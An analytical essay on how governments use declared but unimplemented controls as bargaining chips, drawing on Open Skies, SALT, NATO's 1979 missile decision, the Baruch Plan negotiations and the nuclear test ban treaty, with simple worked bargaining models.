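President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of July 1955 shows how hard it is to identify a joker, because a president can make a proposal sincerely while his secretary of state supports it as a diversion. Eisenhower suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) treats this as a failed attempt at cooperation, meant to reassure each side that the other was not preparing for war. But according to Fearon, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supported the proposal to deflect pressure for arms control from the public and allies while the United States continued an arms race in which it was doing well.

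Threats and demands for payment work only if other governments think the control might take effect. A government that negotiates to stall or to assign blame does not need them to think so, and it can get everything it wanted even if the control never takes effect.

### A worked example

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the threat. Suppose that applying a rule would harm the target country by 10 points, and that the target thinks the holder will apply it with probability p if there is no deal. The target's expected loss without a deal is 10p, so it will concede at most that much. The holder gives up the rule if it makes a deal, so it accepts only a concession worth more than v, the value to it of applying the rule. For simplicity, each point the target gives up is worth one point to the holder.

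| Chance of application (p) | Value of the rule to the holder (v) | Most the target will concede | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 6 | Above 3, up to 6 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 2 | None |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 | Above 1, up to 2 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 6 | None |

If a rule would make its target lose 10 and is worth 3 to its holder, the leverage it gives depends on p, the probability the target assigns to its being applied. At p = 0.6, the holder can get a concession worth up to 6. At p = 0.2, the target offers at most 2, which is less than the rule is worth to the holder, so there is no deal. If the holder then unexpectedly applies the rule, the target loses 10 and the holder gains only 3. Both would have done better with a deal at 5, but the target thought the rule too unlikely to be applied to offer that much.

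In the last row, the holder wants the rule in force more than it wants anything the target will offer. The rule therefore cannot serve as a bargaining chip, even if the holder calls it one.

The two numbers are connected. A holder that values applying a rule at only 1 will give it up for a small concession, but the target may doubt that the holder would ever apply it. If the target can retaliate, applying the rule might leave the holder worse off, which makes v negative. The holder would then accept almost any concession but would struggle to get one, because it would need something other than its own gain from the rule to make the threat believable.

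### Dates, postponements and suspensions

Setting a date for a rule to apply automatically can raise p, the probability that it takes effect. Without a date, officials have to decide to start the rule and take responsibility for the cost. With a date, the rule starts unless they intervene, so it takes effect even if they delay or can't decide. Suppose there is a 20% chance that officials would ever decide to start the rule, and a 40% chance that they would stop an automatic start. Setting the date raises p from 0.2 to 0.6, even though officials support the rule no more than before.

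Trade negotiations offer some evidence that it matters who sets a deadline. Fearon reports that deadlines declared by the negotiators have been largely useless for extracting final offers. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, the main concessions came just before the American government's negotiating authority from Congress expired in 1967. The administration had not asked for an extension, which helped to convince the Europeans that waiting would gain them nothing. Two rounds later, in the Uruguay Round, the parties let deadlines they had declared pass three times while the United States and Europe each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Missing these deadlines threatened the loss of a trade deal rather than the start of a control, but the problem of making the deadlines believable is similar.

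Postponing a date can convince the target that the threat is empty. Suppose the target thinks there is a 60% chance that the holder is serious and will eventually apply the rule, and a 40% chance that it is bluffing and will always postpone. Even a serious holder postpones half the time, perhaps because the talks are going well. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the holder is serious falls to about 43% after one postponement and 27% after two. The most the target will concede falls from 6 to 4.3 and then to 2.7, which is too little for a holder that values the rule at 3.

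This reasoning assumes that the target conceded nothing in return for the delays. If it made a concession for each postponement, the holder was keeping its word, and the target has learned much less about whether the holder was bluffing.

A short suspension lets the holder of a control use it to bargain more than once. When a one-year suspension ends, the threat returns, and the holder can ask for another concession in exchange for suspending the rule again, whereas it can trade a permanent withdrawal only once. The United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, an export control on subsidiaries of restricted companies, for one year in 2025. A suspension also protects the holder if the target breaks its promise to cooperate, because the holder can let the rule come back.

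Suppose the 10 points are what the target loses in one year under the rule. At p = 0.6, it might give up as much as 6 points this year to avoid the rule, and 6 again next year. But it will also spend the year preparing. If it finds other suppliers and halves its loss under the rule to 5, it will give up at most 3, which the holder in the example would refuse. The holder therefore gains most from selling the same concession repeatedly when the target has few ways to reduce its dependence.

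### Why a longer future can delay agreement

In Fearon's model, two states first have to settle on one of two possible deals, and they disagree about which is better. They then have to keep the deal, although each could gain for a while by cheating. Earlier theorists concentrated on the cheating and argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats loses years of future benefits. Fearon agrees that this expectation makes a deal easier to enforce, but he argues that it also makes each state's preferred deal more valuable to it, so each has more reason to hold out.

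If the states do not settle immediately, the expected delay in his basic model is

T = (x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x is what the first state gets each year from the deal it prefers, and y is what it gets from the other deal. Under either deal, the second state gets the rest of a total of 1. Each year without a deal, the first state loses c₁ and the second loses c₂. The discount rate, r, is small if the states care a lot about the future. The delay grows without limit as r approaches zero.

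In Fearon's example, x = 1, y = 0, both costs are 5, and r is 10% a year. The expected delay is one year, and the states agree within the first year about 63% of the time. If r falls to 5%, the expected delay doubles, and the chance of agreement in the first year drops to about 39%. These figures describe the slowest kind of outcome the model allows. In other outcomes, one side may give way at once.

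The formula also shows a weakness of controls that have not yet taken effect. The delay is shorter when going without a deal does more harm, but a control adds nothing to that harm until it starts. The target can therefore wait until just before the start date, when it will know more about whether the holder is serious.

States have no reason to bargain hard over the terms of a deal they think would be unenforceable. Fearon expects them to discuss how to improve monitoring, sign vague agreements for political purposes, or not negotiate at all. If governments quickly agree on a sweeping and permanent limit, they may therefore expect that nobody will hold them to it. Governments can want a working agreement even if the talks are slow and bitter.

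Fearon's main case is the early Cold War. In a June 1955 memo, Dulles argued that the Soviet bloc's economy could not match American arms production indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Someone holding out for a better deal would reason this way. Matthew Evangelista, whose research Fearon discusses, concludes instead that most American officials preferred the arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with Moscow. The memo fits Fearon's reading well, but Dulles was only one of those officials.

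Fearon acknowledges that bargaining theory does not settle whether patience still causes delay when negotiators can choose among many compromises, as they usually can. It is also hard to measure how much a government cares about the future, so he can offer only broad comparisons, such as the contrast between border disputes that last for decades and joint interventions in currency markets, which governments arrange often. Tingley reaches a related result by a different argument. If one side expects to lose bargaining strength, a longer future makes costly conflict more likely, because the other side cannot credibly promise not to exploit its advantage later.

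### Bargaining chips in the SALT negotiations

The best-known tests of bargaining chips come from the arms talks of the 1970s and 1980s. The chips in those talks were weapons rather than controls, which matters because a weapon has a factory and a budget behind it. *The bargaining chip and SALT* (Bresler and Gray, 1977) appeared during the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

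By the end of the decade, supporters had called almost every new American strategic weapon a bargaining chip at some point, according to a participant in the negotiations writing in The Christian Science Monitor in December 1982 (*The bargaining chip theory*). With one important exception, the United States deployed all of these weapons in large numbers. Cruise missiles, for instance, had been called bargaining chips, but by 1982 the Pentagon planned to buy more than 8,500 long-range ones.

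The exception was the antiballistic missile (ABM) system, meant to shoot down incoming warheads. Officials repeatedly told Congress that a vote against ABM would undercut the American negotiator. The funding barely passed the Senate, and the government drastically scaled back its plan for a nationwide system. The two superpowers then agreed to a limit of two sites each, and later one.

Supporters of bargaining chips can fairly count ABM as a success, because the United States paid for a programme and got a treaty limiting the same weapon on both sides. But the writer in the Christian Science Monitor argues that this was the only chip the United States traded away, and that much of Congress and the public had never wanted it. In the worked example, v was low. The writer was campaigning against funding for another missile, the MX, and one exception is weak evidence for a rule, but the pattern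 fits the idea that chips acquire defenders at home.

An administration has to persuade legislators that a weapon is worth having to get money for it as a bargaining chip. Once production starts, an armed service makes plans that depend on the weapon and companies hire people to build it, so both will resist giving it up. If their resistance raises v from 3 to 7, no deal is possible even when the target takes the threat seriously. Gerard Smith and Paul Warnke, both former chief American negotiators at SALT, pointed out that a weapon the country needs should not require a bargaining-chip argument.

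Export controls probably acquire defenders more slowly than missile programs do. A control reduces sales for the country's own exporters, so it has domestic opponents from the beginning. Its defenders are likely to be security officials, legislators who campaigned for it, and any domestic firms that it shields from competition. A government can drop a control that has not yet started more easily than it can drop a half-built missile. But the target can also hear the exporters complaining, and may conclude that the control will never start.

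### NATO's missile decision of 1979

In December 1979, NATO ministers approved deploying 572 American missiles in Western Europe, including 108 Pershing IIs and 464 cruise missiles. They were responding to the SS-20, a new Soviet missile that could reach almost any target in the region. In the same communiqué, NATO (1979) offered the Soviet Union talks on limiting such missiles on both sides. Deployment was to begin in 1983, which gave the Soviet Union what Air & Space Forces Magazine calls "four-year notice".

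The governments had decided that the missiles were necessary, not purely a bargaining chip. An internal report to the ministers stated that arms control had to be "a complement to, not a substitute for" the new weapons, according to *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision*. Other documents in Burr's collection show that American officials thought West Germany needed arms control as "cover" for accepting the missiles. Yet the governments lacked the political will to rule out negotiating the missiles away, and the communiqué ended by promising to reconsider how many NATO needed in light of any results from the talks.

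American and British diplomats had worried about bargaining with weapons that did not yet exist. The Americans noted in November 1978 that NATO's position would initially depend on unfinished programmes. A British representative thought that starting the talks earlier would weaken NATO's bargaining position. His government also feared that arms control would give reluctant allies an excuse not to deploy. The ministers tried to deal with these problems by committing to the missiles before the talks began.

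The Soviet Union tried to make deployment less likely. Before the NATO meeting, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev offered to freeze the number of SS-20s at 120 if the alliance rejected the American missiles. A State Department analyst had predicted a simple offer of this kind, aimed at rallying opposition in Western Europe. *Soviets reaffirm stand* (The Press, 1979) reported that after the decision, a Soviet spokesman refused to negotiate and accused NATO of having "destroyed the basis for negotiations". The threat to deploy also hurt those making it. According to Becker-Schaum, the missile debate played a decisive part in the political shift that ended Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's coalition in 1982.

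Formal talks began in November 1981 and immediately stalled. The following summer the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuliy Kvitinsky, went for a walk in the woods above Geneva and sketched a compromise. The United States would give up the Pershing II, and the Soviet Union would keep only as many SS-20s as there were American cruise missiles. ADST's *Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016), which collects American diplomats' recollections, describes how Washington rejected the compromise after the Pentagon official Richard Perle organised opposition. When Nitze returned to Geneva, neither he nor Kvitinsky raised it again. The compromise suggests that missiles not yet deployed had some bargaining value, though it is unclear whether Moscow would have accepted the terms.

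The first Pershing IIs arrived in West Germany in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out the next day. Talks resumed in March 1985 and led to the INF Treaty of 1987. Under it, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019).

Four years' notice of the deployment brought the Soviet Union into negotiations but produced no agreement. The treaty came only after the United States had begun deploying the missiles, so it is better evidence for the leverage of deployed missiles than of planned ones. Even that conclusion is uncertain, because Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the deployment and the treaty. ADST credits the treaty largely to his rise, NATO's unity and Moscow's preference for giving up a whole class of missiles over facing the Pershing IIs.

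### When the other side accepts

The American opening position in those talks, the "zero option" of 1981, looked very much like a joker. The United States would cancel its planned missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all the comparable missiles it had already deployed. Thomas Graham, a member of the American delegation, recalls that people saw the offer as an attempt to sabotage the talks. Peter Swiers of the State Department says in the same collection that the original instructions were to present the offer, thank the Soviets when they refused, and go home to start deploying. Somebody added a phrase telling the delegation to listen to the Soviet reply, which kept the negotiations going.

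Others had more respectable reasons for supporting it. According to Time, the idea was originally European, although Perle championed it in Washington. The official American history *Milestones* says President Reagan wanted either meaningful reductions or no agreement at all. Swiers thought a total ban would be easier to verify than the "walk in the woods" compromise, because seeing a single missile would prove a violation.

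The Soviets made a similar calculation. According to a National Security Archive account, the drafters of Gorbachev's 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons thought there was almost no chance the Americans would accept it, but expected it to give them a strong negotiating position and propaganda points.

Gorbachev then accepted the zero option for intermediate-range missiles. In 1987 his government surprised the Americans by also agreeing to their demand for inspections at any time and place. By then the United States could not easily withdraw the zero option, because it had insisted that its allies support it and they had publicly committed to it. NATO gave up missiles that its own planners had said it would need whatever happened in the talks.

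## International control of atomic energy, 1945 to 1948

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union responded five days later with its own plan. Neither plan took effect, and historians still disagree about whether either government wanted its plan to succeed. Writers on AI governance often discuss the episode. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, chose to study it because influential people in a country with a monopoly on a new weapon seriously considered giving it up.

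The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control in November 1945. In Moscow that December, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers proposed a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946. The Assembly asked the commission for specific proposals to keep atomic energy peaceful, remove atomic weapons from national armaments, and protect states that complied against violations by others. It wanted the work to proceed in stages, each building confidence for the next.

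American officials were already arguing about those stages. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science office, had drafted a plan in which countries would first exchange scientific information and then accept inspections. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only after that. The State Department's version allowed a later stage to begin before an earlier one was complete. Secretary of State James Byrnes presented a proposal in Moscow that left out key passages on stages. This upset President Truman, and Byrnes had to restore them.

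### Three plans

In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to work out an American position. Its consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer et al., 1946) set out what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. It started from the government's existing commitment to international control.

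The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail. If countries ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to work out whether each plant's output was going into reactors or bombs. The consultants therefore wanted an Atomic Development Authority, under the UN, to own the world's uranium and thorium mines and carry out every activity that could lead to a weapon. Anyone else running such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever they said it was for. Countries could still do research and generate power under licence, using fuel the Authority had "denatured", or treated to make it hard to use in a bomb. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would gain a great advantage if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory.

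The plan did not specify when the United States would stop making bombs or what would happen to the existing ones. Zaidi and Dafoe think the vagueness about existing bombs was probably deliberate, because some Americans wanted to destroy them and others wanted the UN to keep them for policing.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch kept the Authority but gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining. His main additions concerned punishment. His speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), listed five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and obstructing its staff. Baruch warned that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within a year, which left little time for debate. He therefore argued that the permanent members of the Security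 Council should have no veto over punishments for atomic violations.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a convention on 19 June to ban the production and use of atomic weapons. According to a press report from that month, the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, governments would have three months to destroy their stocks and six months to pass laws with severe penalties for violations. Two UN committees would handle scientific exchange and compliance, both under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Baruch had already dismissed this approach, arguing that simple renunciation had failed before. He presumably had promises like the Kellogg–Briand Pact in mind.

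| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The Authority owns the mines and all dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages dangerous plants and inspects or licenses the rest | Nothing passes to an international owner |
| Order of steps | The Authority takes over in stages, and American bombs go last | Controls and penalties start working, then bomb-making stops | Destruction of all bombs within three months |
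| Veto | Left as it was | None over punishments | Kept for all atomic matters |
| Punishment | No set penalties | Swift international penalties | Each country's own laws |

### Who had to go first

The early steps in the American plans were mostly disclosure. According to *The Baruch Plan*, one of the Authority's first tasks would be to collect complete information on the world's uranium and thorium. This duty would apply to every country, but the Soviet Union had more to lose, because its main protection was that outsiders did not know how far its atomic programme had got or where its mines and plants were. The United States would keep its bombs, and go on making them, until an "adequate" system was fully working. If it withdrew before then, it would have a survey of Soviet resources and still have its whole arsenal. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto.

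Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same complaint at the time. He said the Soviet Union held only two cards in the talks, its technical progress and its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

The Soviet sequence shifted the risk to the United States, which would have to destroy its bombs within three months, before it had any reliable way to find out whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some. Any inspections of the Soviet Union would be overseen by a body whose decisions Moscow could block.

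An example with invented numbers shows why neither side would go first. Suppose that a working system is worth 10 points to each government, that the Soviet Union loses 6 by opening its territory, and that the United States loses 6 by giving up its bombs. Whoever goes first loses 6 and gains the 10 only if the other side follows, so going first is worthwhile only if the chance of that is above 60%. In 1946 neither government had nearly that much confidence in the other. The real losses were also less equal. The United States could rebuild a bomb because it knew how, while the Soviet Union could hardly hide a mine again once foreigners had mapped it. This gives some support to the Soviet complaint about the order of steps, but not to a three-month deadline with no means of checking.

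Soviet-bloc delegates also defended on principle their demand to ban atomic weapons before setting up controls. In the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948), the Ukrainian delegate, Dmitry Manuilsky, said that the Americans wanted to control things instead of people's actions. He imagined Chicago banning the slaughter of cattle, and its butchers insisting that the city first take control of the ore used to make their knives. He argued that governments had banned chemical warfare without first taking control of the chemical industry.

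The comparison with chemical weapons was weaker than it sounded. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) points out that the 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of chemical weapons but not their possession. A country cannot hide its use of poison gas in a war, but it could build a few atomic bombs in secret.

Most of the Commission's members accepted the American view that a ban had to be part of a wider system of control. Their first report, however, proposed that the Commission, rather than the United States, would formally decide when each stage was complete. This can't have reassured the Soviet Union much, since most members usually sided with the United States.

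### The votes of 1946 and 1948

Baruch pushed for a decision before the end of 1946. On 30 December, ten countries voted for the Commission's first report, none voted against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The ten were the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), written for the New York Herald Tribune on the day of the vote, shows that it took place in the Atomic Energy Commission, although Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it.

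The Commission had approved recommendations for a treaty, but there was no treaty text to sign. Kihss described the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement. Gromyko made a real concession that day, accepting that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote. But he still wanted a separate ban on atomic weapons without delay, so the dispute over what should come first remained unresolved. The Dutch delegate suggested voting on the veto clauses separately, which might have shown how much of the rest the Soviet Union would accept, but he did not press the idea.

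In March 1947, the Security Council asked the Commission for a second report. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, the Baruch Plan was a "dead letter" by then. In its third report, in May 1948, the Commission recommended suspending its negotiations.

American officials then planned for a Soviet veto. In instructions of June 1948, the US State Department (1948) called a Soviet vote in favour of the reports "unlikely". If the Soviet Union vetoed them, another member should propose simply sending them to the General Assembly, and the United States should argue that this was procedural and therefore not subject to a veto. The meeting of 22 June went much as planned. The Council failed to adopt a resolution approving the reports, and Canada then proposed sending them to the Assembly. Gromyko denied that this was procedural but chose not to block it, and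 the proposal passed by nine votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining.

On 4 November 1948 the UN General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan in Resolution 191, *Reports of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1948). It approved the main findings and recommendations of the Commission's first report and the specific proposals of the second as "the necessary basis" for effective control. It also expressed deep concern at the impasse, asked the five permanent members of the Security Council and Canada to find out whether any basis for agreement existed, and told the Commission to resume work in the meantime.

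In June 1949 the Commission's working committee decided, by eight votes to two with one abstention, that further study was useless until those six governments reported that they had found such a basis. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* records the Soviet Union and Ukraine as the two votes against. Summerscales dates the Commission's end to that year, but the Assembly did not formally replace it until January 1952. In November 1951, the United States, Britain and France were still proposing the majority plan as the basis for atomic control unless someone devised something at least as effective.

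This is a marginal case of a control declared but never put into effect. The Assembly publicly adopted the plan, and Western governments cited it for years, but the Assembly's approval bound nobody. The process stopped even earlier than it does for a treaty that gets too few ratifications to enter into force. The plan's supporters won every vote they could win without Soviet consent, but this brought them no closer to inspecting Soviet mines.

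### The bombs in the meantime

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union slowed its weapons programme while its diplomats talked. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945. The United States had about seven bombs in January 1946, but military planners assumed 196 in one plan that month because secrecy kept them from knowing the true figure. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when he found out how few there were. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the stockpile reached 13 by the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. By 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

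The United States had only seven bombs in 1946, but its offer would also have meant giving up its factories and its lead in knowing how to use them, which together were worth far more. Negotiating was also risky, because a serious exchange of information might have revealed how weak the arsenal still was.

Continued production does not prove that either side was insincere. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan openly allowed the United States to continue production until the Authority existed. The Soviet Union had no bombs to give up, and any government in its position would probably have kept working in case the talks failed. Still, a government that expected an early agreement might have offered to pause some of this work as a sign of good faith, and neither government did.

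### Did they mean it?

The case for sincerity is strongest for the consultants who wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on the historians Gregg Herken and Barton Bernstein, find every indication that they believed it could work. They had designed an organisation in detail, down to where it should put its plants. Some of their proposals were unsound, and other scientists and General Leslie Groves, head of the American bomb project, soon attacked their reliance on denaturing. But the consultants badly wanted an answer, and that is enough to explain why they were too hopeful about a technical fix, without assuming they meant to deceive anyone.

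The officials above them were less committed. Byrnes had hoped the bomb would help him in negotiations with the Soviet Union, and turned to cooperation when it didn't. He also wanted to keep atomic diplomacy in his own department and away from Congress. Truman was interested enough in early 1946 to let a proposal go forward, but lost interest by the middle of the year as he came to see Soviet foreign policy as aggressive. Zaidi and Dafoe call such officials realists, meaning they put national power first, and conclude that the realists supported international control only weakly and dropped it quickly.

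Many of them also thought that the United States could manage well without an agreement. From November 1945, Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it needed less than four. He was counting partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he would not discuss, so other officials could not easily check his estimate. If he had been right, turning down a poor deal in 1946 would have done the United States very little harm for a long time.

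Baruch's motives are the hardest to judge. Shane Maddock argues in *Nuclear Apartheid* that Baruch designed the plan from the start as an obvious propaganda ploy. Zaidi and Dafoe report this view but give other likely reasons for his changes: he did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, he wanted to limit the damage if the Soviet Union broke its word, and he probably wanted to protect private business. They also report that most historians think Baruch and his team regarded the plan as the most the United States could safely offer, and preferred no agreement to a weaker one. On this reading, he would have accepted Soviet agreement to the plan but was not going to work hard to get it.

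The veto clause looks like the best evidence for a ploy, since Baruch insisted on a condition that the Soviet Union was very likely to reject and that added little to the plan. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought it pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, and no vote in the Security Council could stop them. Delegates at the UN privately called the clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*. But Baruch may simply have misjudged how much the clause mattered. He had told the American public and Congress that it was essential, so it was difficult to back down. By the autumn, he would have behaved in much the same way whether he had planned the failure or committed himself by mistake.

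The American press and many delegates took the offer seriously when Baruch made it. Summerscales, writing for Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls even Baruch's version a bold attempt to stop an arms race when only a handful of bombs existed. Nic Lewis, a laboratory historian he interviewed, describes it as a "long shot", because most people accepted that the Soviet Union would refuse its terms on inspection and sanctions. Oppenheimer came to see it as a negotiating position rather than a basis for agreement. By mid-1947 he had given up on the talks, and he visited Baruch's successor to ask that the United States withdraw.

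There is less disagreement about the later talks. Zaidi and Dafoe write that from mid-1946 the US administration had abandoned whatever hope it had and negotiated only for propaganda. It had raised public expectations, so it needed the Soviet Union to take the blame for disappointing them. The State Department's plans for the 1948 vote fit this account, since they dealt almost entirely with what to do after a Soviet refusal.

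Historians generally believe that Moscow did not expect the Gromyko Plan to succeed, but saw it as good publicity and thought the talks might reveal something useful about the American programme. Both governments were therefore seeking what Iklé called side effects of negotiation. According to documents from Stalin's files, which David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, warned in October 1946 that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Within weeks Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November he approved a proposal from his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system.

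This looks more like an answer to bad publicity than a real move towards the American position, because Molotov justified it to Stalin by pointing out that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out control. Holloway concludes that the two men paid close attention to the talks without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, though his memory deserves some caution. Most of the documents also date from the last three months of 1946 and cannot show whether Stalin had been more open to a deal in the spring.

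Even so, the two governments were not quite alike. The American proposal began with people who wanted it to work, then passed to others who cared less and changed the terms. There is no comparable evidence of a Soviet group with a workable plan and any influence over Stalin. That may partly reflect what historians have been able to study, a limitation Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge in their own research.

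### Why better diplomacy would probably not have been enough

The diplomacy was often clumsy. Byrnes offended skeptical members of Congress by leaving them out, and Baruch chose advisers who knew little about atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless argue that better policymaking would not have produced an agreement in 1945 or 1946, because failure was "overdetermined", meaning that removing one obstacle would have left enough others to stop a deal.

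One obstacle was the order of steps. Another was the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, which was unusually severe in this case. Several American generals favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and military planners struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about the country. A thorough survey of Soviet mines and atomic plants would have given them much of the information they lacked. The Soviet leadership also feared that foreign inspectors could undermine its rule at home.

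The United States had reason to keep the bomb because it was demobilising quickly and its officials doubted that their remaining troops in Europe could stop a Soviet invasion. Handing atomic plants to an international authority would not have reassured Moscow. The Soviet physicist Skobel'tsyn wrote in 1946 that such an organisation would probably be American in reality. Disputes over Eastern Europe and Iran, and the discovery of Soviet spies in the bomb project, made agreement even harder.

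These obstacles are less separate than the word "overdetermined" suggests, and Zaidi and Dafoe describe them as interrelated. Officials who expected a long American monopoly had less reason to offer a fairer order of steps, and Stalin had less reason to stop his programme if the Americans would keep their bombs until the last step. A single large change might therefore have weakened several obstacles at once. The changes Zaidi and Dafoe suggest include two equally armed superpowers, fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, or leaders far more frightened of an arms race. They also cite one historian's speculation that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945. Nobody can test these possibilities with only one case to study, but a better negotiator could not have brought about any of them.

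Even a signed treaty would have had technical problems. Denaturing never became a reliable safeguard. The plan to control atomic energy at the mine also depended on uranium being rare, but by the 1950s prospectors had found far more of it than expected in 1946.

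## What unimplemented agreements change in practice

The atomic energy plans of the 1940s did not slow either side's weapons programme. Two later nuclear treaties also never entered into force, but governments showed a good deal of restraint afterwards. They have set off nuclear explosions on only 10 occasions since a test ban opened for signature in 1996, and the United States scrapped missile submarines to stay within a treaty that the Senate never approved. How much of this restraint the treaties caused depends on what the same governments would have done without them.

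### The nuclear test ban

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. Each party promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). By July 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing for the treaty to take effect.

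The treaty still binds nobody because it takes effect only after ratification by 44 named states that had nuclear technology when diplomats drew up the list. Thirty-five of them have ratified. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) explains that Russia wanted the same status as the United States, which had said during Donald Trump's first presidency that it would not seek ratification.

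The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its signatories have started building the network to verify it. The network is planned to have 337 facilities around the world that detect shock waves in the ground, sounds in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles. More than 90% of them are running. A data centre in Vienna sends the readings to all the signatories, who can learn the place, time and size of a suspected explosion within hours. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, has nearly 300 staff and spends about $130 million a year. Governments probably would not pay for all this without a treaty to prepare for, so the network is the treaty's clearest effect.

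The nuclear test ban is an awkward example of a control that was never put into effect, because most states do what it requires and help fund the system that monitors them, even though no state has a duty to carry it out.

Inspectors might settle disputes over suspected nuclear tests, but no country can request an inspection under the test ban treaty until it enters into force. Since 2019 the US State Department has publicly raised concerns about Russian and Chinese activities at test sites, and in late 2025 President Trump accused both countries of testing. Both deny it. WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) quotes Robert Floyd, who runs the CTBTO, as saying that its monitoring network can detect even a relatively small weapons explosion anywhere. American officials seem less sure. A country can muffle a small test by setting it off in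 a large underground cavity, which is called decoupling. On 30 September 2026 the US government's nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, set off conventional explosives under Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the allegations against China.

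American policy on nuclear testing has been unclear for more than a year. On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that he had told the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that this department does not test nuclear weapons. The Energy Department does, in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion, and some listeners thought Trump meant missiles. Russia replied that it would test only if the United States did first. Türkiye Gazetesi's report on the Nevada experiment, *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*, noted that Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume explosive tests.

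Floyd wants China, Russia and the United States to ratify together. Their presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Would governments have stopped testing anyway?

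Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests in the five decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, or about 40 a year. Testing had already fallen sharply by then. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. From 1993 until the treaty opened for signature, only China and France tested, 13 times between them. Another 30 years of testing would have added roughly 1,200 tests at the five-decade average, but only about 100 at the 1993–96 rate. Supporters of the treaty often compare the totals before and after 1996, but using the later rate as the baseline removes more than nine-tenths of the treaty's apparent effect.

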